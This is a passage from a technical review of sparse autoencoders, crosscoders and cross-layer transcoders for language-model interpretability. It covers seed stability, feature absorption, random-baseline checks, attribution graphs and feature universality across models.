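### Whether consistency is attainable

Song and colleagues argue that researchers have accepted instability too readily. They start from a theorem about when a sparse description is unique. A dictionary meets the spark condition if no two different sets of strengths, each with at most k active latents, produce the same activation. If two dictionaries meet this condition and both perfectly reconstruct a varied enough set of examples using k latents per example, they are identical except for the order and scale of their latents.

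The theorem's set of examples has k × C(m, k)² members, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from m. With only 16 latents and three active, that is 940,800 examples, and for a dictionary of realistic size it is more than any possible training set could contain. Real SAEs also don't reconstruct perfectly. The theorem therefore shows that consistency is possible in principle, but only experiments can show whether real SAEs achieve it.

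On artificial data with 16 features, a TopK SAE with 16 latents recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, against 0.63 for the original L1 design. Results were worse when the number of latents did not match the number of features. With 160 latents for 80 features, similarity to the true features was 0.95, but similarity between runs was only 0.77, because an SAE with spare latents can represent the same feature in several acceptable ways. With 80 latents for 800 features, the two similarities were 0.75 and 0.60. Nobody knows how many features a real layer has, so researchers cannot choose the matching size in advance.

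The groups also disagree about which design is most consistent. Song and colleagues got their highest scores with TopK and BatchTopK, while Paulo and Belrose and Gerasimov and colleagues found L1 dictionaries more stable. In GPT-2, with just over 60 latents active per token, 81% of L1 latents were stable, compared with 52% for TopK, but the L1 dictionary explained less of the variance (83% versus 89%). Song and colleagues' L1 dictionaries had many rare latents, which lowered their average score and may explain part of the disagreement.

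Even with a perfectly stable dictionary, the same activation could be described in different ways. For example, a dictionary might contain the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/√2, 1/√2), labelled "blue", "square" and "blue square". The activation (1, 1) is both the sum of the first two directions, each at strength 1, and the third direction alone at strength √2. Two encoders using this dictionary could both reconstruct the activation exactly but give an auditor different lists of active latents. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that, for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs.

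They also give a condition that limits the problem. For any strengths z spread over the latents that are active on two real inputs, the decoder D should roughly preserve length:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for some small δ. The two descriptions of (1, 1) differ by z = (1, 1, −√2), which has a squared length of 4 but decodes to zero, so this dictionary fails badly. When the condition holds, two descriptions of the same activation have to be nearly the same. Nelson and colleagues modified the TopK design with this in mind, and their versions were more stable and reconstructed activations more accurately. Measuring only the agreement between decoder directions, as most of these studies do, would miss this kind of instability.

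### Larger dictionaries

The contents of a dictionary also depend on its size. In the smallest of the three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, with about one million latents, Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco. The four-million-latent dictionary had two in its place, and the largest, with 34 million, had eleven. This is feature splitting, in which a broad latent in a small dictionary becomes several more specific ones in a larger one. Neither version is wrong, since they describe the same concept at different levels of detail.

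Larger dictionaries also contain latents for things that smaller ones lack. The two larger dictionaries had a group of latents about earthquakes with no apparent counterpart in the smallest. Even the largest had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could list them all. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a dictionary would need about a billion working latents to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The reconstruction may still contain information about a concept that has no latent of its own, because several broader latents can together identify a specific thing.

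Leask and colleagues developed a way to distinguish new information from finer detail. They insert a latent from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measure the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent has added information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rises, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, and the reconstruction now counts it twice. Testing every combination would take too much compute, so they used decoder cosine similarity as a guide. Of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 dictionary, 657, including one active on the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size, which showed that the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

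Some latents in a larger dictionary combine several latents from a smaller one, so a larger dictionary doesn't simply add detail. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can describe each object using two active latents. A dictionary with nine can have one for every combination, such as "blue square", and needs only one active latent for each object. The sparsity rule favours the second dictionary even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

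Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. Given the labels of a latent's parts and five latents to choose from, GPT-4o-mini picked the right one 73% of the time, against 20% by chance.

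This is good evidence that many latents are not atomic, but the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The rest could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Even when a direction can be broken into parts, the model may not build it from those parts.

### Absorption

Splitting is usually harmless if the auditor can find all the pieces. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". It also describes a more troublesome form, feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate in particular cases because a more specific latent activates in its place.

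Researchers tested whether Gemma 2 2B's latents track the first letter of a word. One latent at layer 3 seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most such words but not on "short", where a separate latent for "short" was active instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's. But it was about five times as active on "short" as the main latent was on other words, so it contributed a similar amount of first-letter information. Removing it hurt the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". When the researchers first took the "starts with S" component out of this latent, removing the rest had no significant effect.

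The sparsity rule causes this. As with the French legal texts, one latent that combines two directions gets a smaller penalty than two separate latents. If the "short" latent also includes the "starts with S" direction, it can reconstruct the activation by itself while the "starts with S" latent stays off. The "starts with S" latent still activates on other S words, so its label looks right on most examples. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in artificial data by making one feature occur only when another did.

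Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones, and was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. The measure used probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main latent is completely off and a single other latent clearly dominates. It also can't be used after layer 17 of Gemma, by which point the model has moved the first-letter information to another token.

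Absorption makes an inactive latent poor evidence that a concept is absent. A latent labelled "deception" could be active in most deceptive passages but inactive in one kind that has its own latent. Retraining might not expose the gap, because the training objective encourages it in every run. Absorption is unlikely to be the main cause of seed dependence. Allowing more active latents tends to reduce absorption, but Paulo and Belrose found that it also reduced the overlap between seeds.

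### Comparisons with random baselines

If an SAE's dictionary is a discovery about the network, it should do clearly better than one that could not have discovered anything. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) first tested this on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. The SAEs had the right number of latents and sparsity. A feature counted as recovered if a latent had a cosine above 0.8 with it. BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance, a respectable score, but recovered only three of the 3,200 features. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features in the same setting.

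All the features in that test were equally common. When some were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, almost all of them the most common ones. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct well while finding almost none of the true features. TopK's large advantage over BatchTopK may be specific to artificial data, because Gerasimov and colleagues found that in GPT-2 the two designs had almost identical stability and explained variance.

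Korznikov and colleagues then trained partly frozen SAEs, whose label scores came close to those of ordinary SAEs. In the most successful version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This version explained 79% of the variance at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE. It did about as well as the ordinary SAE at changing one fact about a city without changing others.

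A cosine of 0.8 still allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, so these SAEs did learn something. With fixed decoder directions, explained variance fell to 58% and editing was clearly worse. The results show that the usual tests can't distinguish a fully trained dictionary from one that stays fairly close to its random start. This might also help explain why different seeds give different dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

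Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead. They trained ordinary SAEs on Pythia models with random weights and up to 6.9 billion parameters. In many settings, particularly with larger models, the labels scored about as well as those for trained models. Scores fell nearly to chance only when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

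A likely reason is that a random network still gives similar activations to repeated instances of the same word, so an SAE can find easily labeled latents for individual words. But in trained models, latents in later layers were activated by a wider variety of tokens, as would be expected if latents became more abstract, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

Seed stability distinguishes a trained network from a random one better than labels do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the labels could still score highly, but the share of stable latents fell sharply. Stability in the trained model must therefore reflect something the network learned, and not just the text or the SAE's design.

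### A discovery or a useful decomposition

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's latents are a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the features the model uses. Leask and colleagues reach a similar position after studying dictionary size. They are unsure whether canonical units exist and advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

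Song and colleagues reply that a decomposition is more useful if it is repeatable, especially when it supports a safety claim. If latents change with every run, researchers have to label them again each time, and others cannot easily check the findings. Nelson and colleagues add that repeatability is a minimum requirement for finding true features, and that researchers can test it without knowing the true features. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting repeatability alongside reconstruction loss. They write that often fewer than half of the features reappear when the seed changes, although broader groups of related features may be more consistent.

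The evidence supports different answers for different parts of the dictionary. A large group of fairly common latents reappears from run to run, carries most of the information that matters for prediction, and largely disappears when the network is random. This would be hard to explain if those latents were only a convention. A stable latent can still have an inaccurate label, though, because absorption can recur in every run. Nor does variation between runs show that a latent is false, since an oversized dictionary in Song and colleagues' artificial data matched the true features well while varying between runs.

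The claim that a dictionary is complete has much less support. Which rare latents appear depends on the random seed, larger dictionaries keep adding concepts, and the level of detail depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose. An auditor can reasonably take a stable latent as evidence that the network represents a concept if other tests support the latent's label. Failing to find a latent for a concept is much weaker evidence that the network does not represent it.

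## One dictionary for all the layers of a model

Separate dictionaries for each layer list the same feature many times. Lindsey and colleagues illustrate this with two features present at five layers in a row. Partway through, MLPs combine them into a third feature, which is present at the last three layers. Per-layer SAEs would describe these features with 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 latents, and most of the links between latents would only connect a feature to itself at the next layer. An ideal shared dictionary would have three latents, with a link from each of the first two to the third.

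Matching latents across layers after training could remove repeated latents, but differences between random seeds make the matching harder. Training a single shared dictionary avoids the need for matching. A multi-layer SAE uses the same encoder and decoder at every layer, while a crosscoder has a separate encoder and decoder for each layer but one set of latent activations shared by all layers.

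| Design | What the encoder reads | Strengths of one latent on one token | Directions of one latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | one layer | one | one |
| Multi-layer SAE | one layer at a time | one for each layer | one |
| Crosscoder | all layers together | one | one for each layer |

### One direction at every layer

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained one dictionary on all the layers of a model by treating the activation at each layer as a separate training example. The dictionary is otherwise a normal TopK SAE. In a model with 12 layers, each token supplies 12 examples, so training takes about as much compute as training 12 ordinary SAEs on the same text.

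Sharing the weights did little harm to fidelity. On three small Pythia models, SAEs trained on a single layer did best on their own layer, but the multi-layer SAE nearly matched them and was more consistent from layer to layer. Across five Pythia models, it explained 89–92% of the variance, and using its reconstructions raised the next-token loss by 0.40 to 0.57. It did worse on Gemma 2 2B, explaining 79% of the variance and raising the loss by 1.48.

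Because the residual stream carries information forward, Lawson and colleagues expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on. To test this, they used the variance of the layer number to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over the layers. Suppose a latent is active only at layer 3 on one token and only at layer 9 on another, with equal strength. Its variance on each token is 0, but its variance over the two tokens together is 9.

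Real latents behaved much like this one. Over ten million tokens, the average variance of a single latent was 54–88% of the variance for all latents together, so most latents were not tied to a particular layer. But on a single token, the variance was only about 1–10% of the latent's overall variance. A latent was usually active at just one layer for a given token, and that layer changed from token to token.

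One possible reason is that the model uses different coordinates at different layers, so a feature's direction no longer matches the latent's after a layer or two. Lawson and colleagues tested this with the tuned lens, an existing set of learned transformations that translate each layer's activations into something closer to the final layer's coordinates. If a change of coordinates common to all features were the whole explanation, latents should have stayed active across more layers after translation. They stayed active across modestly more layers on single tokens, but their spread over many tokens fell to about 37–41%. A common change of coordinates therefore explains at most part of the effect, although each feature could still rotate in its own way.

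A crosscoder can follow such rotations, but Lawson and colleagues tried a similar design and abandoned it. The design gives each latent one strength for the whole model, so a researcher cannot plot when a latent switches on or off as a token passes through the layers. They also doubted that a joint description makes sense, because early layers mostly represent the token itself and later layers represent more of its context.

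### How a crosscoder works

Let x₁, x₂, … x_L be a token's activations at the L layers. The encoder adds up a contribution from each layer and sets negative scores to zero:

z = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + … + E_Lx_L + b)

Here z is the list of latent strengths, E_ℓ is the encoder matrix for layer ℓ, and b is a bias. Each layer then has its own decoder, which uses the same strengths:

x̂_ℓ = offset_ℓ + z₁d₁,ℓ + z₂d₂,ℓ + … + zₘdₘ,ℓ

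The vector dᵢ,ℓ is the direction of latent i at layer ℓ. It can point anywhere and have any length, including zero if the latent plays no part at that layer. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all the layers and a sparsity penalty:

loss = Σ_ℓ ‖x_ℓ − x̂_ℓ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ(‖dᵢ,₁‖ + ‖dᵢ,₂‖ + … + ‖dᵢ,L‖)

The penalty includes the lengths of the directions because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving a latent's strength and doubling the lengths of its directions.

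Lindsey and colleagues chose to add the lengths of a latent's directions at the separate layers, rather than join the directions into one long vector and use its length. For a latent whose direction has length 1 at each of four layers, the sum is 4, while the joined vector has length √4 = 2. Using the sum makes the loss comparable with the total loss of L separate SAEs, which penalize each layer separately. It also makes layer-specific latents easier to find. When a latent already covers three layers, extending it to a fourth adds 1 to the sum but only √4 − √3, or about 0.27, to the joined length. Using the joined length therefore penalizes latents less for spreading to layers where they are barely needed, but it gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of latents active across the whole model.

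### Fewer latents, more compute

Lindsey and colleagues compared one crosscoder for the residual stream of an 18-layer language model with 18 separate SAEs, one for each layer. They scaled the activations so that each layer counted about equally. When the 18 SAEs together had as many latents as the crosscoder, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss, because many of the SAEs' latents represented the same features at different layers.

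The result is different when the methods are compared at equal training compute. A crosscoder has an encoder and a decoder for every layer, so training one with a million latents takes as much compute as training 18 SAEs with a million latents each. At large training budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

The most important gain for an auditor may be that the crosscoder needed far fewer active latents across the whole model for a given reconstruction error, because it represents a persistent feature only once per token. The researchers describe these results as preliminary. Their impression was that the latents were as easy to label as those of SAEs, but they did not test this systematically.

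One variant of the crosscoder limits each latent to a window of neighbouring layers. This reduced the compute needed for training, but the loss worsened steadily as the window narrowed, and no width kept most of the benefit at a fraction of the compute. Another variant, the weakly causal crosscoder, lets each latent read from one layer and write to that layer and all later ones. This matches the order of the model's computation, in which later layers can't influence earlier ones. It used compute slightly more efficiently than the full crosscoder but needed three to four times as many latents to reach the same loss.

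### Directions that drift

A crosscoder latent has a decoder vector for every layer, so comparing these vectors also shows how a feature's representation changes with depth. In the 18-layer model, most latents had their longest vector at one layer and shorter ones before and after it. For some latents the length dropped abruptly, but for many it stayed substantial across most of the model.

A latent's directions at different layers were much more similar than expected by chance, but they still drifted substantially, even across layers where the latent remained strong. One latent kept a fairly stable direction wherever it was strong, while another was present throughout the model but changed direction rapidly. A dictionary that requires one direction at all layers would have to split the second latent into several. Drift also makes steering harder, because a direction that works at one layer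 may do little at another.

Features would not rotate if layers only passed them along the residual stream, so something must rewrite them. Lindsey and colleagues looked for the cause with a small crosscoder that took the residual stream before an MLP as input and reconstructed both that activation and the MLP's output. The latents formed three clear groups: those present only before the MLP, only in its output, and in both. The output-only latents often represented something more abstract than their inputs. One was active on words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs were latents for the individual words.

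Latents in the shared group had related directions on the two sides of the MLP, but the similarity was low on average and varied widely. The MLP seems to copy many features into the residual stream in a different direction, which would gradually rotate each feature's overall direction.

A latent that grows over several layers is harder to interpret, because its decoder lengths look the same under two explanations. The layers may be computing the feature jointly, each supplying part of it, which Lindsey and colleagues call cross-layer superposition. Or one layer may compute the whole feature and later layers amplify it.

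### Reading from one layer, writing to eight

Decoder lengths have another limitation. They show which layers a latent helps to reconstruct, but not which layers determine whether it is active. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, measured the two separately. Let nₗ be the length of a latent's direction at layer ℓ. Then

norm coherence = (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_L) / (largest nₗ)

This is 1 if the latent has a direction at only one layer and L if its directions have the same length at every layer. For the second measure, they replaced one layer's activation with zeros at the crosscoder's input and recorded the relative change in the latent's strength. If sₗ is the average size of this change for layer ℓ, then

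functional coherence = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_L) / (largest sₗ)

For example, if a latent in a crosscoder for eight layers writes to every layer with a direction of length 1, its norm coherence is 8. If removing layer 3 switches the latent off completely, and removing any other layer changes its strength by 5%, the latent depends almost entirely on layer 3, and its functional coherence is 1 + 7 × 0.05 = 1.35.

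In an ordinary crosscoder for eight middle layers of Pythia 410M, norm coherence averaged above 7, close to the maximum, but functional coherence averaged about 2. Demou and colleagues conclude that crosscoders largely fail to find features that span layers.

This conclusion is too strong if it rests on functional coherence alone. In a weakly causal crosscoder, every latent reads from a single layer by design, so every latent would score 1, however many layers its feature spans. If a feature persists unchanged from layer 9 to layer 16, the latent only needs to read it at one of those layers. Low functional coherence still means that a crosscoder latent is weak evidence that several layers compute something jointly, and that an error at one layer can make the latent inaccurate for all of them.

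Demou and colleagues found other evidence of a problem with ordinary crosscoders in a probing test with six classification tasks, such as identifying a person's profession from a biography or the language of a computer program. For each task, they chose the single latent that best separated the classes and calculated its F1 score, which is high only if the latent detects most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. Ordinary crosscoders scored about 47 out of 100 on the two Pythia models, compared with about 65 for per-layer SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B, the crosscoder scored 51.2 and the SAEs 64.8. On GPT-2 small, however, the crosscoder scored slightly higher than the SAEs, at 67.6 to 65.7.

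### Tying the layers together

Demou and colleagues blame two properties of the crosscoder's design. Its directions at different layers are independent parameters, so nothing encourages a latent to represent the same feature at every layer. The loss also has no term that favours latents that read from several layers. Their factorised masked crosscoder (fmxcoder) changes both properties.

The factorisation builds every weight from three small matrices. In the encoder, the weight that connects coordinate j of layer ℓ to latent i is

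weight = trace(A_j B_i C_ℓ)

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A_j depends only on the coordinate, B_i only on the latent, and C_ℓ only on the layer. (The decoder has the same form, with its own matrices.) A latent can no longer have eight unrelated directions, because the same B_i helps to produce all of them, and all latents share the same C_ℓ. This is a constraint on the form of the weights and not a reduction in their number. In the main experiments, Demou and colleagues chose matrices large enough to give the fmxcoder about as many parameters as the ordinary crosscoder.

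During training, each layer has a 5% chance, for each token, of being masked, meaning that its activations reach the encoder as zeros. The decoder still has to reconstruct the original activations of all eight layers. About a third of tokens have at least one layer masked. When a layer is masked, a latent that reads from several layers can still activate, but one that reads only from that layer can't, which makes the reconstruction worse wherever that latent was needed.

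The results for Gemma 2 2B show what each change contributes:

| Dictionary | Mean squared error | Explained variance | Probing F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer SAEs | 1.58 | 0.870 | 64.8 |
| Ordinary crosscoder | 3.29 | 0.781 | 51.2 |
| fmxcoder without masking | 2.03 | 0.863 | 81.9 |
| fmxcoder with masking | 2.07 | 0.861 | 73.0 |

The masked fmxcoder had over a third less error than the crosscoder but still reconstructed Gemma's activations less accurately than the SAEs did. It was roughly as accurate as the SAEs on the Pythia models and more accurate on GPT-2 small, where its error was 0.33, compared with 0.53 for the SAEs.

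Lindsey and colleagues found crosscoders better than SAEs for a given number of latents, but they counted latents differently from Demou and colleagues, whose crosscoder had a large error. Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder with a set of SAEs that had the same total. Demou and colleagues used the same settings for every dictionary, including 16,384 latents and an average of 64 active per token. Eight such SAEs together have about 131,000 latents, with an average of 512 active per token. The crosscoder's large error fits the earlier finding that SAEs do better for the same compute. The crosscoder's smaller budgets can't account for the whole gap, though, because the fmxcoder had the same budgets and did much better.

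The table also does not support the idea that latents improve when they read from more layers. In Pythia 410M, functional coherence stayed at about 2 with factorisation or masking alone, and doubled only when the two were combined. Yet the version without masking had the best probing score on all four models, and in Pythia 410M, more masking raised functional coherence but lowered F1. Most of the improvement in probing must therefore come from the factorisation.

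Some evidence suggests that latents that read from more layers tend to be more abstract. In the masked fmxcoder for Gemma, a latent for US states and cities had a functional coherence of 6.9 and one for supernatural beings had 6.7, while latents for digits and closing brackets scored 1.0. GPT-4o-mini classified latents by whether the tokens that activated them most shared a meaning or only a surface pattern. It classified 405 latents as clearly semantic in Gemma's ordinary crosscoder and 3,319 in the masked fmxcoder. The comparison did not include an unmasked fmxcoder, so it can't show how much of the increase came from masking.

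All the main results come from one training run per model and design, on eight middle layers. Dictionaries vary so much with the random seed that the two-point difference on GPT-2 small could easily be chance. The gaps of 13 points or more on the other three models are less likely to be. Demou and colleagues used BatchTopK, so their crosscoders lacked the original design's penalty on decoder lengths. It is an open question whether the original design has the same weakness.

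### From lists of features to graphs

A crosscoder describes what a model represents. An auditor may also need to know how the model got from a prompt to its answer, for example to check whether it refused a request because of the request's content or because of one alarming word. A related tool, the cross-layer transcoder, serves this purpose. An ordinary transcoder reads the input of one MLP and predicts its output through a sparse list of latents. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a cross-layer version, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can help predict the output of that layer's MLP and every later one.

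If z_ℓ is the list of strengths for the latents that read from layer ℓ, then

z_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓx_ℓ)

predicted output of MLP ℓ = D₁→ℓ z₁ + D₂→ℓ z₂ + … + Dℓ→ℓ z_ℓ

The matrix D₂→ℓ, for example, holds the directions that layer 2's latents write to the MLP output at layer ℓ. Because the latents predict the MLPs' outputs, researchers can run the model with the transcoder in place of the MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues call the result a replacement model. For an 18-layer model and a transcoder with ten million latents, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident.

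A model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the transcoder's errors back as fixed terms. They also hold fixed the attention patterns, which determine how much information moves between tokens, and the scaling factors that the model applies to its activations. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, and the direct effect of one latent on another becomes a simple product:

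effect of latent s on latent t = strength of s × weight from s to t

These effects are the links in an attribution graph, which runs from the tokens of the prompt through the active latents to the possible next tokens. The errors appear as nodes with no inputs. A full graph can have millions of links, so an algorithm keeps only the parts with the most influence on the output. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes, and the smaller graph explains about a fifth less of the model's behaviour.

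For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the 18-layer model gave "basketball" a probability of 65%. The graph had two main paths. The words "plays" and "sport" activated latents that favour the names of sports in general, and the name "Michael Jordan" activated latents related to basketball. Suppressing either group of latents in the original model greatly reduced the score for "basketball" but had less effect on the other group, as expected if the paths run in parallel.

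Sharing latents across layers makes these graphs simpler. With ten million latents in each case, the average path from prompt to output had 2.3 steps for the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 for a set of per-layer transcoders. The share of influence on the output that traced back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes was 0.61 for the cross-layer version and 0.37 for the per-layer one. On a more lenient measure that gives credit for partial explanations, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.80 and 0.78.

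### Published collections

Training these dictionaries is expensive, so most auditors will depend on published ones. *Interpretability Orgs, Assemble!* (Lin, 2025) announced a joint review of circuit tracing by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, along with open-source cross-layer transcoders. That December, Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, a collection for its Gemma 3 models that includes crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders.

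*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes weakly causal crosscoders for all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each covers four layers, at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth, and has between about 64,000 and one million latents. Cross-layer transcoders, which cover every layer, are available only for the two smallest models. Without special techniques, the compute for these transcoders grows with the square of the number of layers, because each latent needs a direction for every later layer.

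To save compute, McDougall and colleagues built their multi-layer dictionaries from SAEs they had already trained. Joining the SAEs gave them many latents for the same concept at different layers, so they worked through the layers from the earliest, and each time they chose a latent, they excluded the most similar latents in later SAEs. The directions stayed fairly close to their starting values during further training, so agreement between one of these crosscoders and the SAEs it came from is not independent confirmation that a feature is real. The collection includes repeat runs with different seeds for one setting of each crosscoder, which lets outside researchers measure seed stability.

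McDougall and colleagues also generally found, as Ameisen and colleagues had, that cross-layer transcoders give sparser attribution graphs than per-layer ones.

### When a simpler graph leaves out a step

A shorter path is an improvement only if the steps it removes are repetitions. Lindsey and colleagues warned in 2024 that the causal steps described by a crosscoder probably differ from the model's own. Ameisen and colleagues found an example using the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which calls for "Denmark". The per-layer graph contained a path of seven latents that all stood for Copenhagen. The cross-layer graph replaced them with latents at layer 1, which made it easier to read. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, after which the two groups reinforced each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph could not show this interaction.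 If the interaction also happens in the original model, the simpler graph misrepresents how the model reaches its answer.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) argues that training encourages such omissions, and demonstrates one in a small logical network whose true steps are known. For a similar case, suppose four people each answer yes or no. One MLP computes whether Ann and Ben disagree and whether Cara and Dev disagree, and a later MLP computes whether both pairs disagree. Only four of the 16 possible sets of answers meet this condition. A cross-layer transcoder can have an early latent for each of these four sets that writes the final result directly into the later MLP's output. Its predictions are perfect, but its graph runs straight from the answers to the result and omits the second step.

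The sparsity penalty favours this shortcut. Ameisen and colleagues' penalty for a latent with strength z is

λ tanh(c × joined length of its directions × z)

where c is a constant and tanh is a function that levels off at 1. The joined length is the measure that Lindsey and colleagues decided against for crosscoders. An early latent that writes vectors of length 1 to nine MLPs has a joined length of 3. Nine separate latents of the same strength, each writing to one MLP, have a length of 1 each. Because tanh levels off, the single latent incurs at most a third of their combined penalty. Training therefore has a reason to move work into early latents, whether or not the model does the work there.

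It is unclear how often this happens in language models. The 2026 paper reports preliminary evidence that per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes give sharply different explanations of the same behaviour. Nobody knows the steps the model actually takes, and per-layer transcoders can be wrong too, so such a disagreement doesn't show which explanation is right.

Researchers can test a graph by changing latents in the original model, as in the basketball example. Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one latent's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of removing the earlier latent. They also made the same changes in the original model and in the corrected replacement. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps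 than for long chains. Auditors can use it to form hypotheses, but they still need to test them, and a claim that the model skipped a step needs a separate test.

An auditor can't learn from the graphs why the model attended to one token and not another, because the method holds attention patterns fixed. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer to a latent for tokens that follow "(b)" but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

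Unusual prompts cause another gap. Ameisen and colleagues studied a request for password-stealing software written with scrambled spelling and capitalization, which the model refused. Almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. This matters because disguised requests are among the prompts that safety auditors most need to explain. The transcoder's training data probably contained little text like this.

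## One dictionary for several different models

The layers of one model all read from and add to the same residual stream, so we would expect them to share features. Models trained separately have no such connection. If they represent the same things, it is probably because they learned from similar data or for similar tasks. Universality is the hypothesis that different networks learn the same features. If it were true, it would help auditors greatly, because a label for a latent in one model could also apply to the next.

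### Grades of universality

At its simplest, universality means that each feature in one model has a counterpart in another that is active on the same inputs. A further claim is that the counterparts have the same geometry. If the direction for "Monday" is close to the one for "Tuesday" and far from the one for "copper" in one model, the same should be true in the other, even if the whole arrangement is rotated. The most demanding claim is that the models also share circuits, the steps by which a model computes one feature from others. Two models could both have a feature for whether a sum is even but compute it with different circuits, one by adding the numbers first and the other by comparing their last digits.

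Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, use Chughtai and colleagues' distinction between strong and weak universality. Strong universality means that models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits, while weak universality means that they follow the same general principles but implement them differently. Lan and colleagues claim to have evidence only for weak universality.

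There is much less evidence about circuits than about features. Lindsey and colleagues cite Schubert and colleagues, who found similar circuits behind vision models' detectors for the border between fine and coarse texture. They also cite Bricken and colleagues' finding that matching latents in different models have similar direct effects on next-token scores.

Researchers can study shared features in two ways. They can train dictionaries separately and look for matches afterwards, so that training cannot impose the sharing they find. Or they can train one dictionary on several models with a rule that pushes the models to use the same latents, in which case some of the sharing comes from the rule.

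### Dictionaries trained separately

Lan and colleagues made an early measurement of geometry in language models. They took SAEs for two models with the same tokenizer, such as Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, and ran both models on the same text. They paired each latent in one SAE with the latent in the other whose activations correlated most with its own. They then dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, pairs whose five most activating tokens shared no word, and pairs in which one latent was the partner of several others. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained.

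They scored these pairs with two measures that ignore rotation. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) first reduces each model's decoder directions to their main dimensions. It then finds the axes, one in each space, along which the positions of paired latents are most correlated, repeats this for further axes, and averages the correlations.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the distances between latents within each model and checks whether the two models rank those distances in the same order. Suppose that in one model Monday and Tuesday are 0.5 apart, Monday and copper 1.3, and Tuesday and copper 1.4. In another model the distances are 0.6, 1.2 and 1.5, which is the same order, so the score is 1. If a researcher had wrongly matched the first model's "Monday" with the second's "copper", and the first's "copper" with the second's "Monday", the second list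 would be 1.5, 1.2 and 0.6, and the score would be −1.

Lan and colleagues shuffled the pairs and scored them again to get a chance baseline. For layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, against 0.009 for shuffled pairs, and the RSA score was 0.195, against 0.0004. Both scores are far above chance, but the low RSA score means the distances between latents agree only loosely. Middle layers matched best, and the first layer never did better than chance.

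The similarity does not come only from the text. When Lan and colleagues compared an SAE for Pythia 70M with one for a copy of the model with random weights, only about 1% of pairs passed the filters, and both scores were very low.

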